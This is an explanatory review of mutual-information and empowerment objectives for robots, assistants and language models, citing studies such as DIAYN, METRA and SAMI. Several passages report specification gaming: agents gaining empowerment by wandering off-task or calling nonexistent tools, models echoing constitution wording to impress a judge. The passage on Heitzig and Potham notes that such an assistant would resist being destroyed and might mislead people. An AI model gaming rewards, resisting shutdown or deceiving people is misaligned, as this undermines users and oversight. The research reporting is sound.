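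Wu (2021), in *Reinforced Natural Language Interfaces via Entropy Decomposition*, used a game with two pictures and English descriptions to test training on the mutual information between the speaker's message and the listener's choice, given what the speaker saw. Training on this term alone gave worse results than training only on human descriptions, because a message that reliably sends the listener to the wrong picture also has high mutual information with the choice. Combining the term with a reward for correct choices worked best.

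Even then, people understood the speaker only if it had learned from human descriptions. Without any, they chose the right picture 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Wu had the system request a human description whenever the speaker's uncertainty about its wording exceeded a threshold, and tried three thresholds. As requests increased, people's success rate rose from 70% to 79% and then 86%, while the neural listener's fell.

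## Simulated agents rewarded for control or predictability

A simulated agent can convey information only through the physics of its surroundings, so scoring well with meaningless differences is harder for it than for a speaker, though still possible.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. It is the most information that an agent's next n actions could carry about the state they lead to:

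E(s) = max I(A;S′|s).

Here s is the current state, A is a sequence of n actions, S′ is the state after those actions, and the maximum is over all probability distributions over A.

Suppose an agent on a grid can move up, down, left or right or stay where it is, and n = 1. In the center, the five actions lead to five different cells, so empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and have the same result as staying, so there are only three outcomes. Empowerment there is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, which requires choosing actions so that the three outcomes are equally likely. If the agent picked among the five actions with equal probability, it would stay in the corner three-fifths of the time, and the mutual information would be only 1.37 bits.

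*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) shows that when the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps. With two steps, that number is 13 in open space and 6 in a corner. When results are uncertain, being able to reach many states doesn't guarantee high empowerment. On ice so slippery that the agent lands on one of five cells at random whatever it does, empowerment is zero.

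Calculating the maximum only gives each state a value, and the agent then heads for states with high values. As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) note in *Empowerment*, the agent does not choose its actions at random from the distribution that achieves the maximum.

Exact calculation soon becomes impossible, because it has to go through every state and every action sequence. Five actions over five steps give 3,125 sequences, and a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible states. Mohamed and Rezende therefore used the Barber-Agakov bound, with the action sequence as the input and the final state as the output:

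1. The agent tries out action sequences, and a listener network learns to guess each sequence from the states before and after it.
2. The program makes sequences that the listener can recover more probable, while keeping some randomness.
3. Another network learns to estimate the resulting empowerment directly from an image of the current state.

In a world of two connected rooms, small enough for exact calculation, the estimates had a correlation of 1.00 with the true values. Empowerment was highest near the doors in that world, and in the center of a world with a single large room.

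Without any other reward, one agent that looked five steps ahead built a wall to stop lava from flooding its maze, and another learned to escape a predator. When a locked door separated two rooms, empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and then highest near the door. A box that the agent could push raised empowerment in the cells around it, while a fixed box lowered it.

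### Predictive information

Predictive information is the mutual information between past and future observations:

I(past;future) = H(future) − H(future|past).

It rewards an agent for observations that vary but that its earlier observations predict. The table takes the next observation as the future.

| What a robot observes | Uncertainty about the next observation | Uncertainty left after seeing the past | Predictive information |
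|---|---|---|---|
| The same value every time | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| One of eight values at random | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Eight equally likely phases in a fixed cycle | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |

A cycle of T equally likely phases has log₂ T bits of predictive information, so a robot that keeps repeating a routine of 64 distinct positions scores 6 bits, whether or not the routine achieves anything. A robot that stays still and watches a clock hand with twelve positions scores 3.58 bits, although its empowerment over the clock is zero.

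Ay and colleagues (2008), in *Predictive information and explorative behavior of autonomous robots*, proposed predictive information both for classifying robots' behavior and as an objective for developing it. Martius, Der and Ay (2013), in *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors*, used a modified version to adjust the small neural networks controlling robots as the robots moved. They report that the robots explored their possible behaviors systematically. A robot can score higher if its body and sensors allow more varied sensor values. *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) used predictive information to generate a robot's behavior in experiments with people.

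*The use of information theory in evolutionary biology* (2011) argues that predictive information should rise as a robot learns to act appropriately in a complex world, but that it is unclear whether maximizing predictive information would make a robot act appropriately. The cycle example gives one reason to doubt that it would.

### Commitment, planning horizon and choice of variables

An agent that maximizes empowerment tends to keep its options open, even when it would do better to use one. Suppose a charging point lies at the end of a narrow corridor. With a one-step horizon, the agent's empowerment is 2.32 bits in the open room, 1.58 in the corridor and 1 at the dead end, where it can only stay or go back, so it has no reason to go in. It does have a reason if its state includes its battery level and its horizon is long enough for a flat battery to cut off more options than the corridor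 does.

The conflict is sharper when the reward is the mutual information of the agent's actual behavior, called effective empowerment. An agent that always walks straight to the charger has no variation in its actions, so its effective empowerment on the way is zero. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes maximizing effective empowerment and pursuing a goal as "opposite activities", because maximizing it requires randomness that a goal-seeking agent avoids.

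The horizon also determines which places differ in value to the agent. With a horizon of five steps, the agent can reach 61 cells from any cell at least five steps from the nearest wall. It therefore has no preferred direction in the middle of a large empty room, and a door six steps away doesn't change that.

The agent's behavior depends heavily on which variables count as the state. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit with a "sensor", a matrix that selects the parts of the state the agent seeks to control. If the researcher leaves out something that matters, such as a movable box, the agent plans badly around it. Including things that don't matter can be just as harmful. If the corner of the grid had eight useless switches, and the agent could flip one instead of moving, it would have 11 possible outcomes there, or 3.46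 bits, and the corner would score higher than the center. The switches would show which action the agent took but serve no other purpose, much like a stylistic fingerprint in text.

Zahedi, Ay and Der (2009) experimented with chains of robots that were physically connected but did not communicate. The choice of variables affected coordination, and the robots' movement was more coordinated when each wheel maximized its own predictive information. A likely reason is that a wheel's movement is hard to predict when the rest of the chain pulls in another direction.

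### A coding assistant that leaves decisions to the user

An assistant can also try to increase someone else's empowerment. This can help the person even if the assistant does not know what they want, because more control is useful for many goals. Researchers first tested this mostly in grid worlds and simple games.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to code completion. Assistants that suggest long blocks of code often start well and then make a wrong assumption, which the user has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues wanted the assistant to stop where the user has a real decision to make.

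Their argument starts from the information that a person's next token carries about the rest of the program:

I(next token;future text | text so far) ≤ H(next token | text so far).

If the next token is easy to predict, the right-hand side is small, so the person would have little influence by typing it. The assistant might as well type it for them. The method turns this into training data:

1. Pick a random point in an existing program.
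2. Use a language model to compute the probability of the next token in the program, then of the next two tokens together, and so on.
3. Keep the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold, and train the assistant to write that continuation and stop.

Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3. The running product is 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.25, so with a threshold of 0.8 the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the user. The model that computes the probabilities isn't given the problem that the program is meant to solve, so a decision can still get a low probability even if the problem statement settles it.

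The argument has a gap because the inequality gives only an upper limit. An unpredictable token may also have little influence, as when a programmer chooses between two names for a variable. The assistant then stops for a decision that hardly matters, which is a fairly harmless error.

In a double-blind study, 18 people worked on a Python problem for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained with this method. The other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

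| | Trained to stop at decisions | Untrained, up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| People who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.015), but it comes from only 18 people, 14 of whom shared it. A smaller majority, 61%, found the trained assistant's suggestions more relevant, which could easily be due to chance. The averages imply that people accepted about 17 suggestions from the trained assistant and 21 from the other. They seem to have liked fewer and shorter suggestions, but the study can't show whether stopping at decisions was better than just stopping sooner.

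A test with simulated users addresses this better, because some of the comparison models were trained to write continuations of a fixed length, such as 10 or 20 tokens. A larger language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. Its success rate was on average 192% higher with an assistant trained by the new method than with one trained on ordinary continuations. All the experiments used competition problems, and a language model also wrote the training programs, so the results may not carry over to everyday programming.

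This method is unlikely to produce the failures that come from strong optimization. It uses an estimate of empowerment only to decide where to cut existing text, and then trains the assistant by ordinary imitation. The assistant never receives a reward for mutual information, so training does not reinforce new ways of raising it.

### Estimating the empowerment of language-model agents

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) used effective empowerment to measure agents' abilities without scoring them on a list of tasks. They trained two InfoNCE scorers on records of an agent's behavior. Both learned to pick out a later observation, one using only the current observation and the other also using the agent's action. The difference between their scores estimates how much information the action gives about the later observation.

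The researchers could calculate the agent's true empowerment in text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and their estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values. Preventing the agent from reasoning before it acted cut its estimated empowerment in the grid world from 0.19 bits to 0.01 and also lowered its performance.

Results were more mixed in WebArena, a set of simulated websites. Across four language models, empowerment and performance had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 in three of the four types of site. There was no clear relationship on the shopping site, where the main difficulty was reasoning about prices rather than navigating. Across all the sites, the correlation was 0.39. Simpler measures, such as the number of different states an agent visited, had weaker correlations, between −0.04 and 0.16.

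Some agents had high empowerment scores for useless behavior. A Qwen model left a simulated version of Reddit for outside websites, including the real Reddit, in 40% of its runs. It could reach many different pages there, so its empowerment looked high even though it failed the task. In a simulated retail help desk, smaller models called tools that didn't exist. The error messages depended on the invalid call, so the calls carried a lot of information about what came next. These agents had not been trained on empowerment. Training on it would presumably make such behavior more common, and Song and colleagues warn that optimizing for it could encourage agents to game the measure.

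The measure may be more useful for spotting important moments. In one test, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could use a shop's administration panel. GPT-4o, with a memory of its previous step, succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. True mutual information is never negative, so the estimates contain errors, but the gap was large enough to identify the moment when the agent gained more access.

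### Control that is no use to the person

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an assistant can maximize a person's empowerment while making every one of their goals impossible. In their example, the person has one of four possible goals and three steps in which to act, and the assistant chooses between two interfaces:

- One interface blocks all four goals, but at each step lets the person flip any one of seven irrelevant switches or do nothing. That is eight choices at each of three steps, which gives 9 bits.
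- The other freezes the switches and lets the person reach any goal. They can reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or none, which makes 13 possible histories and 3.70 bits.

An assistant that maximizes empowerment chooses the switches.

Rewarding the mutual information between the person's goal and what happens would fix this case. The switches carry no information about the goal when the person is trying to reach it, so they score zero, while the useful interface scores 2 bits. But this reward has the same weakness as in the earlier example of obedient and disobedient speakers. Suppose a person has one of two equally likely goals, and the interface delivers the right one 90% of the time and otherwise fails in the same way for both. The mutual information is 0.9 bits. It stays at 0.9 bits if someone swaps the controls so that asking for either goal delivers the other, even though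 the person then never gets what they want.

Improving people's success rate raises the minimum amount of information that the outcome contains about their goals, but more information does not guarantee more success. In this two-goal example, if people reach their goals 90% of the time, the outcome must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about which goal they had.

The problem with the switches depends on having many things to control that nobody cares about. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments in which every outcome was a possible goal. In these, the state that revealed most about the goal was on average at the 98th percentile for empowerment, although it was the state with the highest empowerment only 58% of the time. Real interfaces have many settings and menus, so they are probably more like the switches than like these environments.

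### Other people's power

Giving one person more control can take it away from others. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested this in 5-by-5 grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They counted a bystander as disempowered if the bystander had less effective empowerment than with an assistant acting at random. The table shows how often this happened in 100 random layouts per row, for assistants that maximized the user's empowerment and for assistants that inferred the user's goal and helped with it.

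| What the assistant can do | Maximizing empowerment | Inferring the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The harm was usually a side effect. In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal. In another, it never freed a bystander trapped in a corner, because this would not have helped the user.

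The results for the two objectives differed most when the assistant could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues think that an assistant pursuing an inferred goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander to prevent them. The empowerment calculation assumes that the bystander moves at random, so it allows for those movements. The objection therefore applies to serving one person in a shared space, whatever the objective, but in these tests it applied more strongly to inferring goals.

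An obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. In a further test, an assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 layouts. The combined reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user did significantly worse, and the mathematics doesn't determine how much weight each person should get.

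Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an answer to that question and also replace mutual information with success at reaching goals. For each goal g that a person might have, C(g) is the probability that they would reach it if they tried, with a discount for delay. Their individual power is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all possible goals and the exponent ζ, which Heitzig and Potham suggest setting to 2, favors reliable options. Someone who can bring about any of eight goals with certainty has 3 bits of power. Four goals that each succeed half the time count for no more than one certain goal. Swapping the controls in the earlier example would reduce C(g) to zero for both goals, so this measure detects the swap.

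The power of a whole group is then

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum runs over people and ξ sets how strongly the measure protects those with the least power. With ξ = 1, two people with 1 bit each have a combined power of 0. If one of them drops to 0 bits, the total is negative however powerful the other becomes. With ξ = 2, even unlimited gains for three others who started with 1 bit each would not make up for that loss. Further formulas combine P over time and over uncertain outcomes, again with extra weight on the worst cases.

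This objective also accounts for people's mistakes, which empowerment does not. Suppose a person is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any other single option. With ζ = 2, the best menu for them has about 19 options, because with more than that, the added errors outweigh the benefit of extra choice. An assistant that maximized empowerment would keep adding options. In another example, the person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, and the assistant asks them to confirm once before it acts.

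Heitzig and Potham also identify troubling consequences. An assistant with this objective would usually let people pause it but prevent them from destroying it, since destroying it would permanently end its help. It might also mislead people about what others will do if that made them more likely to reach their goals. It relies on a list of possible goals and a model of how people behave, so errors in either could make people look more powerful than they are. The analysis so far covers only small theoretical examples, without experiments on people.

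## Simulated agents rewarded for distinguishable skills

In skill discovery, a program draws an arbitrary code z, such as a number from 1 to 16, and gives it to a simulated agent. The agent earns a reward when a discriminator, which acts as the listener, identifies the code from the agent's behavior. The code is like an instruction with no content. There is no right way to carry out "7", so the agent can't disobey it, and the codes are interchangeable. These experiments therefore isolate one part of the instruction problem, which is how an agent learns to vary its behavior when any difference the discriminator can detect earns a reward.

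### How the agent learns skills

For reaching state s under code z, the agent receives

log q(z|s) − log p(z),

where q is the discriminator's probability for the true code and p(z) is the code's probability beforehand. The average of this reward is the Barber-Agakov bound on the MI between codes and states. With 16 equally likely codes, the reward is 2.67 nats if the discriminator gives the true code a probability of 90%, and zero if it can only guess.

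*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) used a discriminator whose input was where the agent ended up. In one test, an agent with 30 codes moved around a grid where a random push knocked it off course 20% of the time. It learned to go to a different small area for each code. Unlike an agent that commits to a sequence of actions in advance, it could correct for the pushes. In a noisy world with four rooms, an agent trained with a second version of the method could reliably reach about 46 different states in 25 steps, compared with about 5 when the agent could not respond to what happened along the way.

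Gregor and colleagues also found that the reward can discourage exploration. When the agent reaches a new place, the discriminator has not yet learned which code leads there and tends to predict the wrong one. The agent then gets a low reward and learns to avoid that place.

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, made the method work with neural networks on more complex simulated robots. Their version, DIAYN, repeats four steps:

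1. Draw a code from a fixed uniform distribution and keep it for the whole episode.
2. Let the agent choose each action based on the current state and the code.
3. After each action, calculate the reward from the discriminator's guess.
4. Use reinforcement learning to make well-rewarded actions more probable, and train the discriminator to recover the code from the states the agent visited.

*Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (2018) presents a general version of much the same loop, in which the discriminator can evaluate a whole trajectory instead of single states.

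The distribution of codes is fixed so that all of them keep being trained. Variational intrinsic control also learned this distribution, and it drew codes that already produced distinct behavior more and more often. The other codes were trained little, and soon only a handful remained in use. Without the constant term −log p(z), the reward in the example above would be −0.11 nats at every step even when the discriminator is 90% sure, so an agent that could end the episode early would do so.

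DIAYN also rewards the agent for acting randomly. Eysenbach and colleagues added this reward because a slight difference in states is enough for the discriminator to tell two skills apart. An agent that moves erratically has to stay well away from the states that belong to other codes, or the discriminator will confuse its code with theirs. Without any task reward, a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah learned to run in both directions and do flips. Ant, a four-legged robot, learned to jump and to walk in curves.

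### Distinct poses

Later experiments with Ant were less encouraging. In *Lipschitz-Constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) gave the robot a continuous code of two numbers. The robot trained with DIAYN took up a different posture for each code but stayed roughly in place. So did one trained with DADS, another MI method, which learns to predict the next state from the code. On both Ant and HalfCheetah, robots trained with these methods ended up closer to their starting state than robots that acted at random.

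In *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park and colleagues also got only poses when they used 16 discrete codes, so continuous codes were not the only cause. Eysenbach and colleagues' Ant did walk, so the outcome seems to depend on details of the training, but nothing in the MI objective itself favors walking.

Posing can even earn a higher reward than walking, although walking changes the robot's position far more. As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are two codes, and the robot holds one knee at 10° for the first and 11° for the second, with random errors of about 0.1°. A discriminator that separates them at 10.5° will almost never be wrong, so the reward is close to its maximum of log 2, or 0.69 nats. If the robot instead walks ten meters left for one code and right for the other, but falls over at the start 5% of the time, the discriminator can't tell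 the codes apart after a fall. The average reward at the end is then 0.95 × 0.69, or 0.66 nats.

Park, Choi and colleagues tested how well learned skills helped HalfCheetah jump over hurdles. Skills from DIAYN and DADS were less useful after 2 million training episodes than after 500,000. The researchers attribute this to the objective's preference for predictable, static behavior.

The knee angle identifies the input with almost no effort from the agent and serves no other purpose, like a stylistic fingerprint in text. A more accurate discriminator doesn't help, because it can detect even smaller differences.

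One remedy is to show the discriminator only the robot's position on the floor, so that the robot gets no reward for adopting different poses. Eysenbach and colleagues found that a similar restriction helped Ant with a navigation task. But someone has to choose the right variables, and a robot trained this way isn't rewarded for learning skills that don't change its position.

### Rewards that grow with distance

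Park, Choi and colleagues changed the reward instead. Their method, Lipschitz-constrained skill discovery (LSD), starts from a discriminator that uses a learned function φ to turn each state into a point in the same space as the code. Let Δ be the change in φ from the first state to the last. If the discriminator expects Δ to equal z, with normally distributed errors, its log-probability is, apart from a constant,

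−½‖z − Δ‖² = Δ·z − ½‖Δ‖² − ½‖z‖².

This is highest when Δ equals z. Since φ can be any function, it can magnify a tiny turn of the knee until the change matches the code. LSD keeps only the first term, Δ·z, which grows as the agent moves further in the direction of the code, and adds the constraint

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y.

Now φ can't magnify movements. If the knee moves by 0.01 units, Δ is at most 0.01 long, while a walk of 10 units can give a Δ of length 10. But adding this constraint to DIAYN's reward was not enough to make Ant travel far.

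Coverage was the number of floor squares the robot visited in 200 runs. LSD covered more squares on Ant and on a simulated humanoid than any method it was compared with, including some that had been set up to focus on position. In a simpler test, a point had to reach random goals up to 80 units away in each direction, although training episodes had lasted only ten steps. LSD reached 92% of the goals, and the better of two DIAYN versions reached 15%.

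If the codes have a nonzero average, an agent rewarded for distance can earn reward by running to the same distant place whatever the code. Park, Choi and colleagues prevented this by using discrete codes that average zero, so that ignoring the code earns nothing on average.

LSD measures straight-line distance between states, which treats all variables alike once their scales match. Waving a robot arm therefore counts as much as moving an object beside it, and is easier. Controllability-aware skill discovery (CSD), which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces this distance with a measure of how unusual a change is for the agent's current skills. CSD trains a model to predict the next state and, in effect, uses the negative log-probability of the actual next state as the distance.

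Suppose the arm's position typically varies by 0.1 units per step and the object's by only 0.001. Apart from constants, the measure divides each change by the typical variation and squares the result. A movement of 0.01 then counts as 0.01 for the arm and 100 for the object. If the agent learns to move the object often and the object's typical variation rises to 0.05, the same movement of the object counts as only 0.04, so the agent can gain more by doing something new.

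Park and colleagues tested the learned skills in a simulated kitchen with 13 possible tasks, such as opening a microwave or lifting a kettle. They checked which tasks the skills happened to accomplish at least once in 50 runs.

| Method | What the reward favors | Kitchen tasks accomplished |
|---|---|---|
| DADS | Distinguishable states | 0 of 13 |
| DIAYN | Distinguishable states | 4 of 13 |
| LSD | Straight-line distance | 2 of 13 |
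| CSD | Changes that are hard to achieve | 10 of 13 |

The agent mastered the sliding cabinet first. The measured distance for moving it then fell, and moving the kettle and the microwave became more rewarding. CSD also covered the most ground with Ant and HalfCheetah, but it may miss useful skills that involve slow movement.

### METRA and the dispute about mutual information

Neither of these papers tested its distance on camera images. Straight-line distance between images is a poor guide to what has happened, since a small turn of the camera can change nearly every pixel, while a long walk across a plain floor may change few. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) therefore used temporal distance, the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to another. This distance doesn't depend on how the program represents the states. The reward is again the change in φ in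 the direction of the code, but now φ may change by at most 1 per step. With a code of length 1, the agent can earn at most 1 for reaching a pose one step from the start, and up to 100 for reaching a place 100 steps away.

METRA was the first method of this kind to teach a simulated quadruped and humanoid to move around in varied ways from images alone. The researchers colored the floor so that the robot could tell where it was. LSD and the MI methods failed on both robots. Park and colleagues present METRA as a departure from MI. MI uses the KL divergence between p(s,z) and p(s)p(z), which ignores the distance between states, and METRA replaces it with the Wasserstein distance, which takes that distance into account.

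Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can a MISL Fly?* that METRA is better understood as a form of MI skill learning (MISL). In practice, METRA's training limits the change in φ on average rather than at every step. They show that the resulting objective for φ approximates a contrastive lower bound on MI, closely related to InfoNCE. When they trained φ directly on that bound, Ant covered as much ground as before.

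The agent's own reward is a different matter. For one step, with d as the change in φ, the contrastive bound is

d·z − log(average of exp(d·z′) over random codes z′).

METRA rewards the agent using only the first term. Suppose there are two codes, +1 and −1, and φ changes in the direction of the correct one.

| Change in φ | Reward with both terms (nats) | Reward with the first term only |
|---|---|---|
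| 1 | 0.57 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 5 |

With both terms, the reward can't exceed log 2 and a small change is enough to get most of it, whereas the first term alone keeps growing as the change gets larger.

Zheng and colleagues call the second term "anti-exploration" and interpret METRA's reward as MI plus an exploration bonus. Based on this interpretation, they built a simpler method, contrastive successor features, which performed about as well as METRA across six simulated robot environments. But when they included the second term in the reward, so that the agent maximized MI alone, the method failed to discover skills on Ant.

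So the two groups disagree more about what to call METRA than about what works. A contrastive MI bound can train the function that compares states, but the agent also needs an incentive to make large differences between states. The form of the comparison also matters, since performance collapsed when Zheng and colleagues replaced d·z with other ways of scoring a match.

### Choosing which variables should change

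Rewarding large differences between skills can have unwanted side effects. For example, a robot that should fetch a cup may travel a long way and knock over objects in its path. *Focused Skill Discovery* (Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen, 2025) assigns each skill one or more target variables. The agent receives the usual skill reward for those variables and a penalty for changing any others.

The researchers tested this in small grid worlds. In one, the agent could collect four tools in four rooms. They measured the fraction of all possible states the agent could reach by chaining skills together, and added up the results for chains of different lengths.

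| Original method | Coverage score | With target variables and the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Variational intrinsic control | 0.35 | 1.86 |
| DIAYN | 0.62 | 1.69 |
| LSD | 0.61 | 1.84 |

An earlier method, DUSDi, tries to limit side effects by penalizing MI between the code and the variables that should not change. It explored about as well as the new method but was worse at preventing damage. Colaço Carr and colleagues explain that side effects can be bad even when they are the same for every code, which makes the MI low. For example, if every skill makes a robot arm knock over a cup of coffee, the spill gives no information about which skill the robot used, so the MI is zero and there is no penalty.

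In another world, the agent had to fetch treasure from a patch of mud without leaving too many muddy tracks. Only agents with the focused skills succeeded, and they still succeeded when the task reward no longer depended on the tracks. They failed without the penalty and did slightly worse when it was too strong. The researchers supplied the list of variables in advance, which is easy in a grid world but much harder for a robot with only a camera.

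### How far this carries over to language

The successful methods all specify what counts as a difference, either with a distance or with a list of variables. Text has no agreed distance. "Take the pills" and "Don't take the pills" differ by one word and have opposite meanings, while two paraphrases may share hardly any words. A neural network can measure how similar two texts are in meaning, but a speaker can exploit its weaknesses, as the captioning networks did with CLIP.

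The distances that work for robots don't transfer easily to language models either. A language model can write any sentence of 20 tokens in 20 steps, so the number of steps is a poor measure of how much two sentences differ. CSD's measure could do harm because it favors improbable changes. Physics ensures that a robot's improbable changes are still real ones, such as an open microwave, whereas a language model's most improbable next word is usually nonsense.

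Greater distance is often the wrong aim. Asking how many legs a spider has and how many a scorpion has should produce the same number, and a request to correct one spelling mistake should change only one word.

Choosing which variables the listener sees seems more promising. If the instruction concerns length, a listener that sees only the word count can't reward a pirate accent. A separate check could then penalize changes to the facts, much like the penalty for side effects. As in the coffee example, a penalty on MI would not catch a speaker that adds the same false statement to every reply, because the statement reveals nothing about the instruction.

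## Language models trained on contrasts between instructions

In skill discovery, the codes start with no meaning, so an agent can't disobey them. A pretrained language model, however, already tends to write somewhat shorter text after "Be concise" than after "Be lengthy". Two recent methods try to strengthen such tendencies without human ratings. In both, the model writes responses under different instructions and then trains on the contrast between them.

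### How SAMI works

Fränken and colleagues call their method SAMI, short for self-supervised alignment with mutual information. The method has five steps, and each round of training repeats the last three:

1. A language model writes principles and their opposites. For dialogue, one principle asks for detailed and insightful responses, and its opposite asks for vague ones. A second principle asks the model to suggest alternatives to illegal or harmful requests, and its opposite tells it to answer everything and disregard ethics and law.
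2. A program picks one version of each principle and joins them into a "constitution". Two principles with two versions each give four constitutions.
3. For each query, the program draws two constitutions, and the model writes a response under each.
4. The program computes the log-probability of both responses under both constitutions, which gives a matrix of four numbers.
5. An update to the model's parameters makes the matching pairs stand out from the others.

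Here is such a matrix with invented numbers, in nats, for constitutions that differ only in the first principle.

| | Long response, written for "be detailed" | Short response, written for "be vague" |
|---|---|---|
| "Be detailed" | −40 | −21 |
| "Be vague" | −42 | −20 |

The column loss measures how well the model's probabilities identify which constitution produced a given response. The long response is e² times as likely under "be detailed" as under "be vague", so the model gives the right constitution a probability of 88%. For the short response, the probability is 73%. The loss is InfoNCE with a contrast set of two, where the listener's probabilities are computed from the speaker's.

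The row loss compares the probabilities of the responses under a given constitution to identify which response belongs to it. Under "be vague", the short response is much more probable, as it should be. But it is also more probable under "be detailed", by 19 nats, because short texts have higher probabilities than long ones. The row comparison is a valid estimate of MI only if both responses are equally probable overall, which Fränken and colleagues assume in their derivation. SAMI's loss is the average of the row and column losses.

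After each round, the improved model writes new responses, but training starts again from the original model. The first round has two parameter updates, the second four and the third six, each on a batch of 128 queries. The final model is therefore only six updates from the original.

### Dialogue

In the first experiment, Fränken and colleagues trained the pretrained version of Mistral 7B, a small open model. Claude Opus, a much stronger model, wrote the principles, and the researchers shortened them by hand. The queries came from a public collection of requests to chatbots. For each of 250 ordinary ("helpful") queries and 250 potentially harmful ("harmless") ones, GPT-4 then chose the response that better followed the constitution containing both good principles.

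After three rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the original in 66% of the helpful comparisons and 77% of the harmless ones. These figures correct for length because GPT-4 tends to favor longer responses. When asked how to pick a lock, the original model listed the tools, while the trained model responded that picking locks is often illegal and recommended a locksmith.

The researchers also compared the SAMI model with Mistral 7B Instruct, which its developers had trained to follow instructions. With a second method of correcting for length, the SAMI model won 54% of the comparisons on helpfulness queries and 58% on harmlessness queries. Only the 58% result is clearly different from a tie, so the claim that SAMI beats ordinary instruction training holds for at most one type of query.

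Some of the sample responses restate the constitution. The trained model introduced a pumpkin pie recipe as "detailed and insightful", the exact words of the principle, although the original model's recipe was about as detailed. It declined to give an actor's email address because that was "not within the scope of my constitution". Asked for pranks with a pen, it began by citing the constitution and then listed five ideas, the first and last of which were identical. These phrases make the constitution easier to infer from the response, and a judge looking for signs of it may reward them, but they would only puzzle a user who had never seen the constitution.

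The pen example also shows a real change, because the original model had refused to suggest any pranks. But the training contrast may not be the only cause. Fränken and colleagues had removed responses that began with "I'm sorry" from the training data, and this alone could make a model refuse less often.

### Summaries and new principles

The second experiment tested whether SAMI needs a strong model to write the principles. Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B learned to summarize Reddit posts under constitutions that specified whether summaries should be either concise or lengthy, and either comprehensive or incomplete. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained models' summaries after three rounds.

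| Trained model | Writer of the principles | Against the same model before training | Against Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | 71% | 47% |
| Mistral 7B | Claude Opus | 70% | 44% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | 62% | 65% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Claude Opus | 62% | 69% |

Using a stronger model to write the principles made almost no difference. This makes sense, since even a weak model can state principles as simple as "be concise" well. The last column makes Mixtral's results look better than they are, because Mixtral already won 58% of comparisons under Claude's principles before training.

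The original Mistral 7B was also easy to beat. In one sample it repeated the same sentence about a worried man until it reached its length limit, while the trained model wrote a normal summary. Some of the wins probably come from avoiding such breakdowns rather than from following the principles more closely.

Progress was uneven across rounds. With principles from the weaker writer, Mistral 7B won only 29% of comparisons with the original model after the first round. With Claude's principles, its win rate rose to 76% in the second round and fell to 70% in the third. The fall could be chance or an early sign of too much optimization.

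The third experiment used Llama 3 70B and 20 principles with their opposites, including requests for emojis, Shakespearean language and pirate talk. The model trained on the first 15. The other five were for satirical, philosophical, motivational, analytical or sarcastic summaries. The trained model won 60% of comparisons on the training principles and 63% on the new ones. When it could reason about the constitution before writing, the figures were 69% and 67%.

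So the model seems to have learned something more general than 15 separate habits, although some of the new principles resemble old ones, such as sarcasm, which is close to the humor it had practiced. In one case, a person wrote about feeling lonely after a breakup. The original model answered in pirate talk but mostly gave advice, such as that there were plenty of fish in the sea. The trained model retold the person's story in pirate talk, as a summary should.

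### MI values above the ceiling

Fränken and colleagues report that the lower bound on the conditional MI before training was 1.27 for helpful queries and 1.91 for harmless ones. These values are surprisingly high, because with two constitutions neither the row nor the column estimate can exceed log 2 (1 bit, or 0.69 nats).

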